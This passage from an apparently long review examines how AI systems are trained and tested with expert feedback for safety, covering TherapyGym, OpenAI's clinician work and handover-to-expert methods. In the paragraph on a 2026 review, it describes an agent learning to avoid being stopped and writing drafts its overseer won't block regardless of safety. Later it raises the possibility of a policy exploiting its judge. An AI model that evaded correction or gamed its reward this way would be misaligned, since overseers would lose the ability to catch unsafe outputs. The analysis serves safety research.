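Saunders and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, letting the policy learn about danger from a model of the world. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) does this with a learned reward model. Human contractors explored a 3D environment safely for 160 hours, and the researchers used the data to build a simulator. They then fitted a reward model to 10 hours of human feedback on hypothetical behaviour in the simulator. In an object-collecting task, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. Almost all the remaining unsafe events were the contractors' own mistakes. This result is strong evidence that a policy can learn from human judgements of danger without acting dangerously. However, the method depends on the simulator, and patients are much harder to simulate than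 a room of objects.

Another remedy was to let the robot decide when it needs the expert's help, as in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025). After 5,000 steps, the robot performed about as well as one under continuous human supervision, and it asked for help less often than robots using two earlier methods. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) keeps the human supervisor but displays where the system is about to go, so the supervisor can step in before it gets there.

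Some researchers want to remove the human supervisor. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant vigilance limits training through fatigue, delay and cost. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to give control back, though a human can override it. Such an agent does the Blocker's job and could have the same weakness, since the policy may find dangers that the agent doesn't recognise.

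*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, warns that an agent rewarded for finishing a task may learn to avoid being stopped. A policy that loses reward whenever the nurse blocks a draft could likewise learn to write drafts that she doesn't block, whether or not they are safe. The review recommends recording separately whether a person prevented harm, supplied training data, judged an outcome or approved a change. Otherwise, a lab may count the same takeover as evidence of safety and as training data. Human work can also increase while takeovers fall, because people may spend the time they save on labels and audits.

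### A therapy chatbot with separate rewards for skill and safety

For a system that talks to people, most of the risk comes after release. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to provide cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which therapist and client examine the client's thoughts and test them in daily life. Supervisors of human therapists use a scale that rates 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and assigning homework, from 0 to 6. The researchers added checks for four safety failures. One is giving medical opinions or recommending medication, and the other three are failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in functioning.

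Two licensed CBT practitioners rated a set of 116 simulated conversations without knowing which model had played the therapist. Their ratings did not train a reward model. The researchers used them to check a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored conversations from written instructions and examples. They also dropped two skills on which the practitioners agreed too little. The reward for a conversation was

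R = Σ (skill score / 6) − 0.1 · (number of safety failures),

with the sum running over the nine remaining skills.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained through conversations with patients simulated by another language model. The simulations were based on 13,093 profiles that the researchers had generated from 106 originals. The policy held several conversations for each profile, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

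Under the formula as printed, ignoring a suicidal crisis lowers the reward by less than 0.17, the penalty for losing one point on one skill. However, the published training curves stay below 0.7, which suggests that the software averaged the skills instead of adding them up. In that case, a safety failure lowers the reward as much as losing about five skill points. Either way, ignoring a crisis carries the same penalty as ignoring someone's difficulty in functioning, and high enough skill scores can offset both penalties.

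Clinicians rated conversations from before and after training without knowing which were which. The conversations' average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The failure rates by category in the table come from the February version of Huang and colleagues' paper. The average failure rate includes medical advice, for which every rate was zero.

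| Rated by | Reward used in training | Skill | Crisis missed | Abuse missed | Impairment missed | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Language model | Skill only | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Language model | Skill and safety | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Clinicians | None | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Clinicians | Skill and safety | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

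Safety improved along with skill only because the reward included safety. When trained on the skill reward alone, the policy scored much higher on the therapy skill scale but became slightly less safe. The transcripts suggest why skill can improve without safety. According to the project page for *TherapyGym*, when a patient said that journaling brought back the fear, the untrained model suggested breathing exercises, while the trained one asked where in the body the fear was strongest. This is better technique, but it wouldn't help the model notice that someone is in danger.

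The clinicians still found a missed crisis in a fifth of the trained model's conversations, and no improvement on abuse. They also saw less improvement than did the language model whose scores had served as the reward. The two agreed on the average failure rate before training, but afterwards the language model put it at 0.13 and the clinicians at 0.20. A gap like this would be expected if the policy had begun to exploit the proxy, but it could also be chance. All the category rates are multiples of 0.1, as they would be if the clinicians had rated ten conversations with each version. If so, even the fall in missed crises from five to two is weak evidence of improvement. If seven misses were spread at random over 20 conversations, the untrained model would get five or more of them about 17% of the time.

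The language model had mixed results as a safety test. It caught about 90% of the failures that the experts flagged, but its F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was only 0.55. This implies that roughly 60% of its flags were false alarms. The February version reported 99% accuracy, which is much less informative because a judge that never raised a flag would also be highly accurate if failures were rare.

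The clinicians who did the labelling were blind to the model, but they were co-authors and so not independent of the project. All the patients were simulated, and Huang and colleagues do not endorse using language models for therapy.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

Some ChatGPT users are in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the models' responses, or gave general advice. OpenAI released the resulting model on 3 October 2025, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and claimed that it gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of the behaviour OpenAI wants. This claim is based on real traffic, and OpenAI also gives results from automated tests and from clinicians. The table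 shows the reduction in undesired responses by each measure. For the automated tests, the reduction is calculated from the published pass rates.

| Subject | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
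| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians' figures are the smallest in every row. They are hard to compare with the others because they compare against a different older model. They are also relative reductions, given without the underlying rates, so 52% could mean a fall from 40% of responses to 19%, or from 4% to 2%. Clinicians agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases, which would be little better than chance if about 80% of the responses were desirable.

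The estimates from real traffic depend on finding rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Even a detector that caught 95% of these messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 21 safe messages for every one it correctly flagged. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

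The same network of clinicians wrote ideal responses and rated the results. OpenAI doesn't say whether any individual did both, or how it used the ideal responses in training. The evidence supports a real improvement by the company's own standards, but it doesn't show whether fewer users came to harm.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported an update for risks that emerge gradually. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. Clinicians advised on when to create the notes and how long to use them. In internal tests, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% and 52%, respectively.

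In October, OpenAI had estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. A rate of 95% can't improve by 50%, so the May tests must have been harder or measured something else, and the company's figures don't form a single trend.

### When to hand over to an expert

Since these systems still fail in some dangerous conversations, they need a way to pass cases to a person. In principle, a system should do so when

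p · q · L > c,

where p is the probability that it is about to make a dangerous error, q the chance that the expert would catch the error, L the harm it would do and c the cost of the expert's time. Suppose a missing insulin warning is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of the nurse's time, and she needs 5 minutes to check a draft. If she catches every error, she should see any draft with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of lacking the warning. If she catches only three in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 in 600, because each check prevents less harm. Telling her why the software sent her the draft might raise q.

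The difficulty is estimating p. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, with mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A novice policy that has mastered its training tasks meets unfamiliar ones, and at every step a second policy decides whether the novice or an expert should act. The second policy has to learn its rule without access to the expert. The score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

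Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice should hand control to an expert, in 19 environments. Some methods hand over when the novice's confidence in its next action is low, and others when the situation looks unlike the training data. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and handing over at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods based on confidence did significantly better than those based on unfamiliarity in 10 of the 19. Much better handovers are possible, since policies that could practise with the expert under test conditions did substantially better in 10 environments. These policies usually needed to observe the situation itself, not only the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that a novice trained only to work alone doesn't learn a usable measure of its own uncertainty.

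A clinic still shouldn't choose at random which drafts to send to a nurse. If the software sent her a random 20%, about 80% of the dangerous drafts would bypass her. The benchmark measures average reward, so it doesn't single out rare disasters. Its experts were also programs, and each step of their help carried the same penalty.

When a single mistake is irreparable, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step, so a system with a 99.9% chance of being safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the algorithm can ask less and less often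 and still be nearly as safe as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with an algorithm that acts alone in situations close to earlier queries and asks for help otherwise.

The guarantee depends on the mentor's skill, so a nurse who overlooks missing warnings would pass that weakness on to the system. The rule also needs a measure of similarity that distinguishes dangerous messages from harmless ones. The message about high blood sugar after lunch looks like hundreds of harmless ones, so a clinic would be safer with a fixed rule that sends every question about an insulin dose to the nurse.

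### What a sound test would need

The experts who grade a system should not be the ones whose corrections trained it. If the same nurse does both, for example, the system gets credit for copying her habits, and the test misses the errors she overlooks. The graders should also not know which version of the system wrote each reply.

Dangerous cases need their own test set. If a system handles n of them without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in such cases is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dangerous cases with no failures.

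Experts should also score new outputs during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (May 2026) describes experiments with stories and research plans. On texts similar to the starting policy's, the inadequate first-round proxy agreed with the expert about as well as later proxies did, so a test on old drafts would have missed the difference between them.

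Finally, a test should measure what happens to patients, because their opinions can improve when their health doesn't. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 people to use a fitness app with or without a language-model coach for four weeks. Those with the coach enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly in its benefits and spent over five times as long in the app. Both groups became more active, but the group with the coach showed no clear advantage, though the study was too small and short to rule one out.

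| Study | Graders separate from the trainers? | Dangerous cases? | Fresh expert scores during training? | Outcomes for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Not needed, since the games show the catastrophes | Yes, every one counted | Only in the first 4.5 hours | No, video games |
| Raina and colleagues | No expert judged the final images | No | No, a network scored the images | No, phantoms |
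| Jeong and colleagues | Yes, for ten admissions | No | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Blind, but co-authors | Yes, apparently few | No | No, simulated patients |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Same network of clinicians | Yes, chosen to be difficult | Not reported | No |
| *Efficiently Aligning Language Models* | No, the same language model | No | Yes, from a language model | No |
| Jörke and colleagues | Not applicable | Yes, in a separate safety evaluation | Not applicable | Yes, physical activity |

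No row has a clear yes in every column. Jörke and colleagues measured outcomes, but for a chatbot that follows an established counselling programme, not a policy trained on corrections. Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the therapy chatbot Therabot significantly reduced depression and anxiety, so trials with patients are feasible.

The clinic could run a randomized trial in which patients receive replies drafted by the model from either before or after its training on the nurse's corrections, with a clinician checking every reply in both groups. The trial would need to be very large because serious harm is rare. If serious low blood sugar followed one message in 1,000 and training halved that rate, the clinic would need about 47,000 messages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Glucose sensors also record milder episodes, which are far more common,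 so a trial that counted those could be much smaller.
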